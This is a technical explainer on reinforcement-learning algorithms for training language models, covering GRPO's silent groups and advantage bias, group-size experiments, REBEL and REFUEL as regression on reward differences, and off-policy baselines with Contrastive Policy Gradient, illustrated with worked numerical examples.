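Suppose each response independently earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, there is no reward difference to train on. At p = 0.5, this happens for 50% of pairs and under 1% of groups of eight. At p = 0.1, it happens for 82% of pairs and 43% of groups of eight.

Bay and Yearick call these silent groups and estimated how common they are in Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems. The data include how often Llama 3.1 8B solved each problem in 64 attempts.

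| Answers per problem | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups that are silent | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

In this calculation, about 11% of the problems would give no training signal at any group size, because the model's 64 attempts at each one either all succeeded or all failed.

Bay and Yearick's main result gives the size of a GRPO step for the groups that are not silent. Suppose m of the G answers are right. The standard deviation of the marks is s = √(m(G − m))/G. A right answer has the advantage (1 − m/G)/s, and a wrong one has −(m/G)/s. Adding up the contributions and dividing by G gives

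GRPO step = s · (average ∇log π of the right answers − average ∇log π of the wrong answers)

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, s, which is also the multiplier on its step. With eight answers, the multiplier is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when only one is right, and zero when all eight get the same reward. Without the division, as in the variant Dr. GRPO, the multiplier is s², or 0.25 and 0.11 in the first two cases. The division therefore shifts training towards problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. In very large groups, an equal gain in the probability of a correct answer, p, counts 2.3 times as much at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.5. The relationship between s and the step is exact when rewards are 0 or 1, for the first step on fresh samples, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty.

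DAPO, another GRPO variant, uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose responses all get the same reward and samples more until the batch is full. Bay and Yearick simulated GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO on 6,000 artificial problems with groups of eight. After 150 steps, the solve rate on the initially hardest quarter of problems was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Each problem had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not help with another, whereas in a language model it would. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained language models on an arithmetic puzzle and got the best results from DAPO with dynamic sampling switched off.

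Another option is to compare each answer with a fixed constant instead of the group mean. Training then still lowers the probability of the answers when the whole group is wrong. This is a return to absolute reward, which makes sense here because a checker's mark is meaningful without comparison to other answers.

### What is biased about group advantages

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that the group mean is a biased estimate of p among groups that contain both right and wrong answers, which are the ones that change the policy. Over all groups the estimate is unbiased, so the result is narrower than the title suggests.

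On a hard problem with p = 0.1 and groups of eight, 43% of groups have identical rewards and so give no gradient. Almost all of these groups are entirely wrong, with a mean of 0, so the mixed groups must average 0.176 to bring the overall mean to 0.1. The advantages in the mixed groups, computed as reward minus group mean, are therefore too low by 0.076 on average. The error has the opposite sign for easy problems and disappears at p = 0.5. When p is below 1/G, every mixed group gives advantages that are too low, because even one right answer raises the group mean to 1/G.

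Yang and colleagues conclude that training gives too little credit to right answers on hard problems. In the example, a right answer's true advantage is 0.9, but its group advantage averages 0.79. Nearly all of this gap comes from including the answer's own reward in the mean, which multiplies the advantage by a constant 7/8. RLOO would give 0.9 almost exactly. The larger distortion is on wrong answers in mixed groups, whose advantage averages −0.17 when it should be −0.1.

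If the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, dropping groups whose responses all receive the same reward doesn't bias the policy gradient, because those groups contribute zero to the sum. Replacing them with mixed groups from other prompts makes the whole update larger but leaves the relative weight of the prompts unchanged. The weights change only if the trainer keeps resampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group. A hard problem with a success rate of p = 0.1 would then count 1.76 times as much as before.

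The paper's remedy adjusts the advantages according to how difficult each problem is for the current model. It improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. Given the argument above, the gain more likely comes from putting extra weight on hard problems than from removing an error in the gradient.

The bias can also occur with continuous rewards if the trainer skips groups whose rewards are too close together. If the trainer uses a reward model and doesn't skip these groups, hardly any groups drop out, so the bias is negligible. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias, because the standard deviation is calculated from the same selected groups.

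### Two responses or sixteen

If a group is only a collection of pairs, one pair per prompt might be enough. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *It Takes Two* by running GRPO with two and with sixteen responses per problem. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each run went through 7,500 mathematics problems ten times, generating 150,000 responses with two per problem and 1.2 million with sixteen.

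The two-response runs took 21% as long as the sixteen-response runs and reached 98.1% of their performance. The second figure overstates how well pairs worked, because the models could solve many of the problems before training. Averaged over the five training runs and five benchmarks, accuracy was 22.4% before training, 38.3% with two responses and 39.4% with sixteen. Pairs therefore achieved about 94% of the improvement, which is still a very good result with an eighth of the responses. Sixteen responses did better in 19 of the 25 comparisons, including all 15 with the smaller models.

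The two-response and sixteen-response runs differed in more than group size. Each update used 512 responses, which came from 256 problems in the two-response runs and 32 in the sixteen-response runs. The two-response runs made an eighth as many updates, at a learning rate eight times as high. There was no sixteen-response run with the higher learning rate and an equally small budget, so the main comparison can't separate the saving due to pairs from the saving due to faster learning on less data. The objective also changes a little, because *It Takes Two* proves that the advantage in two-response GRPO, averaged over possible partners, is r − p, without the extra weight that large groups put on very hard and very easy problems.

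In a longer run on one dataset, with resampling of silent pairs, training with two responses per prompt reached higher test accuracy than training with sixteen and took less time. Another experiment in the paper varied the group size from 2 to 16 without dividing by the standard deviation, using the same number of passes through the data for each size. Training followed a similar course at every size, but the training reward rose with the total number of responses.

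In RLOO, averaging the reward contrasts over all pairs in a group is the same operation as subtracting an estimated baseline, and larger groups make both the average and the baseline less noisy. Wu, Ma and colleagues attribute GRPO's success to the contrast between right and wrong answers and say that an accurate baseline matters little, but the equivalence in RLOO suggests that these are not competing explanations.

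They also argue that small groups don't have to miss rare successes on hard problems, since eight visits to a problem with two attempts each are as likely to produce a right answer as one visit with sixteen. This holds when the total number of attempts is the same, but in their main experiment each problem got 20 attempts in the two-response runs and 160 in the others. If the model's chance of solving a problem stayed at 1% per attempt, it would have an 18% chance of finding a right answer in the two-response runs and an 80% chance in the others.

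Larger groups performed better in other experiments. Lian reports steadier training and higher accuracy with larger groups in both GRPO and DAPO. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), GRPO runs with 64 or 128 responses per problem generated 8,192 or 16,384 responses per step. Their peak accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was higher than that of runs generating 2,048 responses per step: by 2.7 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.5 points at 4 billion, 0.1 at 8 billion and 3.6 at 14 billion. Because the larger runs sampled four or eight times as many responses per step, they show the effect of more sampling but provide little evidence about how to divide a fixed number of responses among problems.

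Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, come closest to separating the two. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models using groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses. For the same number of problems, groups of 32 gave the lowest error. For the same amount of computation, small groups did better when the budget was small, and large groups did better when it was large. This is consistent with pairs performing well in the short, low-compute runs of *It Takes Two*, although Tan and colleagues tested no group smaller than four.

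## How can a policy be fitted directly to reward differences?

REBEL (regression to relative reward based RL) uses the reward difference as a target for the log-ratios instead of as the weight on an update. Gao and colleagues derive this target from the formula for the best policy.

### Deriving the loss

REBEL trains in rounds. Each round starts from the current policy, π_t, and aims for a policy that earns more reward without moving far from it:

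maximise E[r(x,y)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

This is the usual objective, except that the reference is now the policy from the previous round. A larger η allows a bigger move. The best policy has the same form as before:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp(η r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the log-ratio:

r(x,y) = (1/η) · [log(π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) + log Z(x)]

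Since this holds for every response, one could sample responses and adjust the policy until the two sides match. But Z(x) is hard to compute because it is a sum over all possible responses. For summaries of 53 tokens, the length in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the sum has about 10^249 terms. Sampling can estimate it, but a few rare, high-reward responses may dominate the sum. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, warn that such estimates can be highly unstable when the KL penalty is weak.

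But, as in DPO, subtracting the equation for y′ from the equation for y removes log Z(x):

r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = (1/η) · [log(π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) − log(π_{t+1}(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x))]

DPO then puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry model. REBEL has two reward scores, so it can use the squared error between the two sides:

loss = ( (1/η) · [log(π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x))] − [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] )²

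REBEL therefore estimates neither Z(x) nor the prompt-level offset. The algorithm is short:

1. Start with the supervised fine-tuned model as π_0 and choose η.
2. Draw a batch of prompts. For each one, sample y from π_t and y′ from a base distribution μ, which can be π_t again or an existing dataset.
3. Score both responses and store their log-probabilities under π_t.
4. Train the policy to minimise the average loss over the batch, keeping the stored numbers fixed.
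5. Call the result π_{t+1} and go back to step 2.

The method uses no value network or clipping. On TL;DR, Gao and colleagues used batches of 512 prompts and made four passes over each batch.

### The running example

With η = 1 and the reference policy as π_0, the best first-round policy is the one already worked out, which gives summaries A, B and C probabilities of about 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. The table compares it with the policy that fits only the pair A and B, with log-ratios of 0.5 and −0.5.

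| Pair | Reward difference | Log-ratio difference, best policy | Log-ratio difference, policy fitted to A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 0.52 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | −0.48 |

If both responses in each pair come from π_t, the average loss is 1.22 before training and 0 for the best policy. Fitting only A and B, even perfectly, lowers it to just 1.09. A language model uses the same parameters for every pair, so learning from one pair can improve or worsen its fit on others.

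### Repeated rounds and the original model

Because each round measures the KL penalty from the latest policy, the policy can keep moving away from the supervised fine-tuned model. After t exact rounds, the policy is proportional to π_0(y|x) · exp(tη r(x,y)), so in the example it would end up always choosing A.

To prevent this drift on TL;DR, Gao and colleagues subtract a second KL penalty from the reward itself:

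r(x,y) = reward model score − γ · log(π_t(y|x) / π_0(y|x))

With exact rounds, the log-ratio against π_0 would settle at the reward model score divided by γ, plus an amount that is the same for all responses to the prompt. The resulting policy is the best one for the usual objective with β = γ. So γ determines the policy that training approaches, and η determines how fast it gets there. With their values of η = 1 and γ = 0.05, twenty exact rounds would move the log-ratio 64% of the way to its final value.

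REBEL's implementation still depends on the absolute level of the reward in one way, because it gives any response that exceeds the length limit a fixed reward, −1 on TL;DR and −4 in the chat experiments. Adding 5 to the reward model's scores for one post would therefore increase the reward difference between a finished summary and an overlong one by 5. REBEL is invariant to prompt-level offsets only when both responses exceed the limit or neither does.

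### An exact fit is mirror descent

If the loss is zero for every possible pair, then (1/η) times the log-ratio, minus the reward, is the same for all responses to a prompt. The new probabilities must add up to one, so this shared value equals −(1/η) · log Z(x). REBEL then finds the best policy for the round without computing Z(x), because the language model's probabilities are already normalised.

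Repeating this update is mirror descent, an optimisation method that measures step size with a distance suited to the problem, here the KL divergence between policies. Each step multiplies the probabilities by exp(η r(x,y)) and rescales them, which raises the expected reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that after t exact steps, the expected reward is at most log(C₀)/(ηt) below the maximum. Here C₀ is one divided by the starting model's probability of giving a best response, averaged over prompts. In the example, C₀ is 1/0.2 = 5.

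| Exact rounds (η = 1, no second penalty) | Probability of A, B, C | Expected reward | Shortfall from 2 | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.30 | – |
| 1 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.18 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.16, 0.04 | 1.76 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.93, 0.07, 0.01 | 1.92 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

This result explains the goal of REBEL, but no training run achieves an exact fit on every response a language model could write. Gao and colleagues call the assumption of an exact fit extremely strong and use it only to build intuition.

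### One Gauss–Newton step is natural policy gradient

A second result links REBEL to natural policy gradient, a method from 2001. An ordinary gradient step can change the policy a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the parameters affect the probabilities. Natural policy gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, the average of ∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x)ᵀ over sampled responses. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, F would have about 2 × 10^18 entries, far too many to store.

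The Gauss–Newton method solves a least-squares problem by replacing the model's predictions with a linear approximation and finding the exact solution for that. Gao and colleagues prove that one such step on the REBEL loss, with both responses drawn from π_t, changes the parameters by

η · F⁻¹ · average of ½ (r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) · ∇[log π(y|x) − log π(y′|x)]

F⁻¹ is new, but the average is the same pairwise policy gradient as in P3O and two-sample RLOO, where each response's reward is the baseline for the other.

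Suppose again that the example policy has one adjustable logit per summary. The ordinary gradient is 0.26 for A, 0.09 for B and −0.35 for C. A step of size 1 along it gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.35 and 0.37. This raises B too much and A too little, because the gradient scales each logit's change by how often the policy already writes that summary. Natural policy gradient removes this scaling and changes the logits by 1, 0 and −1, which gives exactly the best policy, with probabilities of 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. The match is exact because log-probability differences in this small model are linear in the logits.

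Gao and colleagues say that multiplying by F⁻¹ leads to better performance than RLOO. But they train with AdamW, a standard gradient-based optimiser, rather than with Gauss–Newton steps, so REBEL gets the benefit of F⁻¹ only to the extent that AdamW comes close to solving the regression in each round.

### The regret bound

The main theorem drops the assumption of a perfect fit and requires only a small error on average. Let ε be an upper limit on the expected loss after each round, measured on new prompts and new pairs from the training distribution. Let π* be any policy we want to compete with, and define the coverage coefficient

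C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses

C is large if π* often gives responses that the base distribution μ rarely produces. After T rounds with a suitable η, at least one of the policies has an expected reward that falls short of that of π* by no more than a quantity of order

√(1/T) + √(Cε)

The first term comes from moving in small steps, and the second from fitting the rewards on one distribution of responses and relying on the fit for another. If π* always chooses A and μ is the reference policy, C is 5. For whole texts, C can be enormous. If π* makes every token of some 48-token summary twice as likely as μ does, C is at least 2^48, or about 3 × 10^14, and the bound is useless unless ε is tiny. Gao and colleagues point out that less demanding measures of coverage can replace this worst-case ratio.

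The first term isn't small in practice either. In the proof, it is 2A · √(log|Y| / T), where A bounds the advantages, |Y| is the number of possible responses and T is the number of rounds. For 53-token summaries and advantages of up to 10 points, reducing this term to one point would take about 230,000 rounds, while one pass through the 117,000 TL;DR posts in batches of 512 gives about 230 rounds. The proof also requires η to be at most 1/A, or 0.1 here, whereas the TL;DR experiments used η = 1. The term is this large partly because the proof starts from a policy that gives all texts equal probability, and a fine-tuned model is a far better starting point. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but it can't predict how well a particular run will do.

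It also assumes coverage. When both responses come from the current policy, C depends on policies that training has not yet produced. If the policy stopped writing good summaries early on, C would become very large. Huang and colleagues prove that this need not happen, at least when policies and rewards are linear in the same fixed features. In that setting, the number of samples and gradient steps that REBEL needs with two fresh samples per prompt grows only polynomially with C₀ and the desired accuracy. With high probability over prompts, every policy during training gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model did.

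Updating the reference policy every round is essential to this proof. Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt where the starting model gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. REINFORCE still needs exponentially many steps on it, whether it has no KL penalty or one anchored to the starting model. The expected reward rises throughout, but for a long time the probability of the best response is close to zero, and so is the gradient that could raise it. Huang and colleagues expect pairwise regression with a fixed reference to be prone to the same failure. Their problem is a worst case constructed to show this failure. The proof for REBEL also has a demanding condition, since the regression error allowed in each round shrinks at least as fast as 1/T².

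### Is the regression error small?

Gao and colleagues expect ε to be small because large language models are flexible enough to fit reward differences. As evidence, they show that when they train a model with 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, the loss stays low relative to the range of the rewards, most of which lie between −10 and 10.

The range of the rewards is a poor standard for judging the loss, because it includes differences between posts, which cancel within each pair. A policy that hasn't changed predicts a difference of zero for every pair, so its loss is the average squared reward gap, which was 1.22 in the running example. A loss indicates a good fit only if it is well below this average. Two summaries of the same post from the same model may get similar rewards, which would make the average small, especially at the sampling temperature of 0.1 that the paper lists, if training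 also used that setting. The training loss also isn't quite the theorem's ε, which refers to new prompts and responses.

At the start of a round, all log-ratios are zero, and the gradient of the REBEL loss is the pairwise policy gradient times a constant. For the pair A and B with η = 1, the gradient starts at a relative strength of 1, falls to 0.5 when the gap between the log-ratios reaches 0.5, vanishes at the target gap of 1 and reverses beyond that. With a single gradient step per batch, REBEL would be the same as two-sample RLOO apart from the scale of the update, so the target matters only if training brings the gap near it.

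Gao and colleagues' policy can't have fitted the reward differences closely in one setup, where they trained Llama 3 8B for chat with η set to 1,000,000 in the first round, 10,000 in the second and 100 in the third. With η at 1,000,000, fitting even a reward gap of 0.01 requires a log-ratio gap of 10,000, which would multiply the odds of one response relative to the other by e^10,000. The error then hardly shrinks as the policy changes, and the loss acts as a policy gradient weighted by the reward gap. The learning rate and the number of passes determine how far the policy moves. In this setup, the regression error ε is about as large as it would be for an untrained policy, so the regret bound can't explain the good benchmark scores that followed.

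The TL;DR runs are closer to the theory, but they don't behave like exact rounds. Gao and colleagues tried four values of η with the 2.8-billion-parameter model:

| η | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the fine-tuned model | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| Win rate against human summaries | 55.5% | 59.9% | 70.2% | 62.5% |

The policy moved much less with η = 2 than with η = 1 over the same number of rounds, although with exact fits it would have moved further. Gao and colleagues recommend starting with η = 1 and say that η needs tuning.

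### Does the theory favour differences over absolute reward?

The regret bound only matches the strongest known guarantees for policy optimisation in this setting, including those for natural policy gradient. It also provides no comparison with regression on absolute reward when Z(x) is known.

A regression on absolute reward would have the same solution as REBEL. A response's residual is the difference between the two sides of the reward equation, with log Z(x) included. For each prompt, the absolute loss is the mean squared residual, which equals the variance of the residuals plus the square of their mean. When both responses come from π_t, REBEL's expected loss is twice that variance. Both losses reach zero at the best policy and nowhere else. The advantage of pairing is therefore that it removes the need to know Z(x), which is unknown, and the theory shows no further benefit.

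Huang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with absolute methods. Their upper bound on the number of samples REBEL needs to bring the shortfall in reward below a small number s grows as 1/s³. Their bound for a simplified PPO that uses absolute rewards also grows as 1/s³, but with an extra factor for the number of features. For a regression that replaces the log Z(x) term with the mean reward, the bound grows slightly faster, as 1/s^3.5, because the substitution biases the regression's target. These bounds come from particular proofs, so a smaller bound doesn't mean that a method learns faster.

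All of these guarantees concern the reward the algorithm receives. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), which extends REBEL, notes that a learned reward model only noisily approximates the annotators' preferences. A policy fitted perfectly to the reward model's differences would reproduce that model's mistakes about which summary is better.

### Which pairs to compare

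By default, Gao and colleagues draw both responses from the current policy. The proof of the regret bound requires at least one response to come from that policy, so that the regression is accurate on the responses the policy gives.

For chat, they also tried sampling five responses to each prompt, ranking them with the reward model and training on the best and the worst. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes this as a common way to build datasets for reward models, along with a variant that pairs the best response with a random one from the rest.

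In the running example, selection makes the pairs much more informative. The average reward gap rises from 0.82 points for two random summaries to 1.61 for the best and worst of five, and the share of pairs with no gap falls from 38% to 3%. However, selection requires generating five summaries instead of two and discarding three, and a middling summary such as B appears less often in the training pairs.

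Selecting pairs like this would bias a policy gradient, which is correct on average only when the samples come from the right distribution. Regression avoids this problem because, under the best policy, the difference between the two log-ratios equals η times the reward difference for every pair, however it was chosen. If the fit is perfect and the pairs connect all the responses, selection doesn't change the solution. With an imperfect fit, selection changes how heavily training weights each error.

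Gao and colleagues argue that the scheme also suits their theory because the best-of-five responses cover better policies and the worst-of-five responses still cover the current one. The claim about the worst-of-five responses is true only in a weak sense. In the example, A is the worst of five only if all five summaries are A, which has a probability of 0.00032, compared with 0.2 under the policy itself. The bound would therefore grow by a factor that depends on a ratio of 625. A better argument is that the best and worst responses together cover the policy well, since A is the best of five in 67% of cases. The proof also treats the two responses as independent, but the best and worst of the same five are not.

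REBEL can also work without a scalar reward. Human preferences are sometimes circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce this. For such cases, Gao and colleagues use a preference model that compares two responses directly, and replace a response's reward with how well it does against other samples from the current policy. The regression is otherwise the same, but the guarantee requires μ to cover all rival policies instead of just one.

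### Conversations with several turns

The simplest way to apply REBEL to a conversation is to treat everything before the last reply as a fixed prompt and train only on that reply. The earlier turns then usually come from a dataset, so the model doesn't learn to handle conversations shaped by its own replies.

REFUEL ("regressing the relative future") extends REBEL to this case. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, a team that largely overlaps with REBEL's, build each training pair as follows:

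1. The current policy talks to a user, real or simulated, up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two different replies at that turn.
3. Each version of the conversation continues separately to the end, with the current policy writing the remaining replies.
4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

REFUEL uses the same loss as REBEL, fitting the difference between the two replies' log-ratios to the difference between their final scores. The score difference is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values, which are the expected final scores if the current policy handles the rest of the conversation. REFUEL therefore doesn't need a second network to predict future rewards.

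Taking the difference cancels anything that depends only on the shared beginning, but it keeps a reply's effect on the user's next message, as it should.

Gao and colleagues prove a regret bound like REBEL's, but multiplied by the number of turns and with a second coverage coefficient for the conversations the policy reaches. They also prove that REFUEL can succeed under a weaker condition than a standard analysis of natural policy gradient requires. For a policy that is linear in fixed features, the standard analysis assumes that those features can predict the Q-values. REFUEL needs them to predict the Q-values only up to an arbitrary offset for each conversation so far, because that offset cancels in the difference between two replies. The gain comes from removing the part that the replies share, which an absolute method can also do by subtracting each feature's average over replies and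 fitting advantages instead of Q-values.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 70B played the user in conversations of up to five turns, and the trained model was Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 compared the results with those of the untrained 8B model on 500 conversations. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model or training method | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no further training | 70.4 | 55.4 | 61.2 |
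| RLOO, last turn of the model's own conversations | 46.2 | 46.2 | 48.0 |
| REBEL, last turn of the model's own conversations | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, any turn, earlier turns from the dataset | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, after two rounds | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

REFUEL beat the much larger 70B model at turns four and five but was well behind it on average. Its lead of 2.4 points over the better REBEL variants could be due to chance, since each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points. The evidence is stronger in a second experiment, where the user's questions came from a dataset and didn't depend on the replies. REFUEL's win rate there was 79.6%, against 73.4% for the best REBEL variant, on a set of reasoning tasks called UltraInteract, and 82.8% against 80.2% on Anthropic's dialogues.

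These experiments test how to handle several turns. They don't compare reward differences with a learned baseline, because all the trained models learned from pairs and Gao and colleagues left out PPO because of the compute it requires. They do compare two uses of the same difference, since REBEL fits it as a target and RLOO weights a gradient by it. With pairs from the last turn of the model's own conversations, REBEL had a higher win rate than RLOO in all three tests, by 6.2 points with the simulated user, 5.2 on Anthropic's dialogues and 3.2 on UltraInteract with fixed questions.

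## What changes when the responses come from another model?

REBEL samples at least one response in each pair from the policy it is training, and P3O samples both from a recent copy of that policy. Many training runs are instead off-policy, meaning that they use responses written by people, by a different model or by a copy of the policy that is many updates old. A baseline affects only the noise in the gradient when training is on-policy, but it can change which policy the training ends with when training is off-policy.

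### Why the baseline matters

A baseline b contributes −b · E[∇log π(y|x)] to the gradient. This expectation is zero for the policy's own responses, but for responses from another distribution μ it is

Σ_y μ(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x)

and this is usually not zero. It is the direction in which the policy imitates μ, the same direction that supervised fine-tuning on the data would follow. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show that subtracting a positive baseline therefore pushes the policy away from the data, while subtracting a negative one pulls it towards them.

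Prompt-level offsets no longer average out either. Suppose the summaries in the running example come from a weaker model that writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. The policy being trained still matches the reference, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Without a baseline or a KL penalty, the expected gradient for the three logits is 0.05, 0.075 and −0.125. If every reward is 5 points higher, the gradient becomes −0.70, −0.675 and 1.375, and training makes C, the worst summary, more likely. More samples wouldn't help, because this is already the expected gradient.

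Subtracting the average reward of the data fixes this. The average is 0.25 with the original rewards and 5.25 with the higher ones, and the gradient is 0.0875, 0.1125 and −0.2 in both cases.

### Importance sampling

The standard fix is importance sampling, which weights each response by π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where π is the model being trained and μ is the model that generated the response. P3O does this for responses sampled from a slightly older version of the model. With these weights, the average of ∇log π(y|x) is zero again, so subtracting any baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

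Importance sampling increases variance because each response's weight is a product of ratios over all its tokens. Suppose each token's ratio varies independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean squared weight is then 1.01^48, or 1.6, for a 48-token summary, and about 21,000 for a 1,000-token solution to a mathematical problem. In the second case, roughly 21,000 weighted solutions would provide as much information as one sampled from the model being trained. Importance sampling also requires the probability of each response under μ, which is unknown for text written by people.

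### Contrastive Policy Gradient

Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, propose a method, CoPG, that needs neither the weights nor μ's probabilities. It starts from the regularised reward, which is the reward minus the KL penalty for a single response:

R(y) = r(x,y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Under the best policy, the regularised reward R(y) equals β log Z(x) for every response y to a prompt x. A policy is therefore the best one exactly when all responses to a prompt have the same regularised reward, and one can check this on responses from any source, including another model.

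Let D be the log-ratio of y minus the log-ratio of y′. For each pair, CoPG maximises

[r(x,y) − r(x,y′) − (β/2) · D] · D

The penalty has a factor of β/2 because differentiating D² brings down a 2. The gradient then contains the full penalty:

[R(y) − R(y′)] · ∇[log π(y|x) − log π(y′|x)]

If both responses come from the current policy, the CoPG gradient is the two-sample RLOO gradient, up to a constant factor. Averaged over pairs from μ, it is equivalent to using the average regularised reward of the data as each response's baseline. CoPG thus uses the second response to estimate the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, and any offset shared by the two responses cancels within the pair.

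Completing the square turns the objective into

(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))² / (2β) − (R(y) − R(y′))² / (2β)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the squared difference between the two regularised rewards. Flet-Berliac and colleagues use this simpler form in their code. For A and B with β = 1, the objective is D − D²/2, which peaks at the correct log-ratio difference, D = 1.

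Their main theorem is that the best policy is the unique optimum if the reference policy and the distributions the two responses are drawn from all have the same support, meaning they give positive probability to the same responses. This is because, as with REBEL, only the best policy brings the squared form of the loss to zero on every possible pair.

But no dataset contains every possible pair, and fitting only A and B doesn't determine their combined probability. A policy can fit that pair perfectly while giving the worst summary, C, a probability of 0.81. Le Roux and colleagues describe the same weakness in DPO, whose objective can improve while the better response becomes less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls further. So off-policy, the theorem describes where training ends up with complete data. The result of a real run depends on how the model generalises to responses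 it hasn't seen.

### CoPG and REBEL

The two squared losses differ only in which policy they measure log-ratios against. REBEL uses the previous round's policy, and CoPG uses the fixed reference. With η = 1/β, the losses are identical in REBEL's first round. After that, REBEL's target keeps moving unless a second KL penalty restrains it, as on TL;DR, while CoPG's target stays the same throughout training.

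The fixed reference makes the regression harder. With β = 0.06, which gave the highest reward in CoPG's language-model experiment, a reward gap of 1 point corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 16.7. REBEL with η = 1 would cover a gap of that size in rounds of 1 each, and it can sample new responses between rounds. CoPG has to fit the whole gap at once, possibly on data that look less and less like the policy's current outputs.

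### The bandit experiment

Flet-Berliac and colleagues test the theory on a bandit problem with three arms, whose fixed rewards are 2.5, 2 and 1. The reference policy picks each arm equally often, and β = 0.5. The data mostly contain the worst arm. The first choice in each pair follows probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the second follows 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. They train each method on 10,000 of these pairs for 100 passes, in batches of 512.

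They measured regret, the gap between the best policy's value and the trained policy's value on the usual objective, including the KL penalty. CoPG reached zero regret, while policy gradient without a baseline became worse than the untrained policy. Policy gradient with the policy's expected reward as a baseline, computed exactly rather than estimated by a value network, improved but converged to a biased policy. IPO, which learns from preference labels, also improved but converged to a biased policy.

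One can calculate where the reward-based methods are heading by finding the policy at which the expected update is zero.

| Method | Probability of arms 1, 2, 3 | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.29 |
| CoPG | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 0 |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | 0.19, 0.25, 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Policy gradient, exact expected reward as baseline | 0.81, 0.17, 0.02 | 0.015 |

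Without a baseline, the positive rewards pull the policy towards the data and so towards the worst arm. With the expected reward as the baseline, there is a small error in the opposite direction, and the policy picks the best arm slightly too often for the given KL penalty.

The experiment by Flet-Berliac and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the baseline has to be the one in their derivation. Their expected-reward baseline leaves out the KL penalty, but the reward from which they subtract the baseline includes it. At the best policy, every arm has a regularised reward of 2.125, but the expected reward is 2.318, so the baseline is 0.19 too high and pushes the policy away from the data. If the baseline included the penalty, it would also be 2.125 at the best policy, and in this problem the expected update would be zero only there. An accurate value network trained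 on regularised rewards could then lead to the same policy as pairing.

Coverage is also easy in the bandit, where about 1,450 of the 10,000 pairs include the best arm. A dataset of summaries probably never includes the best possible summary of a post.

### Centring the penalty as well as the reward

Even with the data's average reward as the baseline, off-policy training can end at the wrong policy. In the earlier example of the weaker model's summaries, without the KL penalty, the expected gradient is 0.0875 for A, 0.1125 for B and −0.2 for C, and it doesn't change as the policy changes. B's logit grows fastest, so the policy ends up always choosing B, only because the data contain B three times as often as A. On-policy training would correct this, since A would be sampled more often as its probability rose.

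CoPG avoids this because it includes the penalty in the reward difference. As B's log-ratio rises, B's regularised reward falls, so the push on B stops at the right point.

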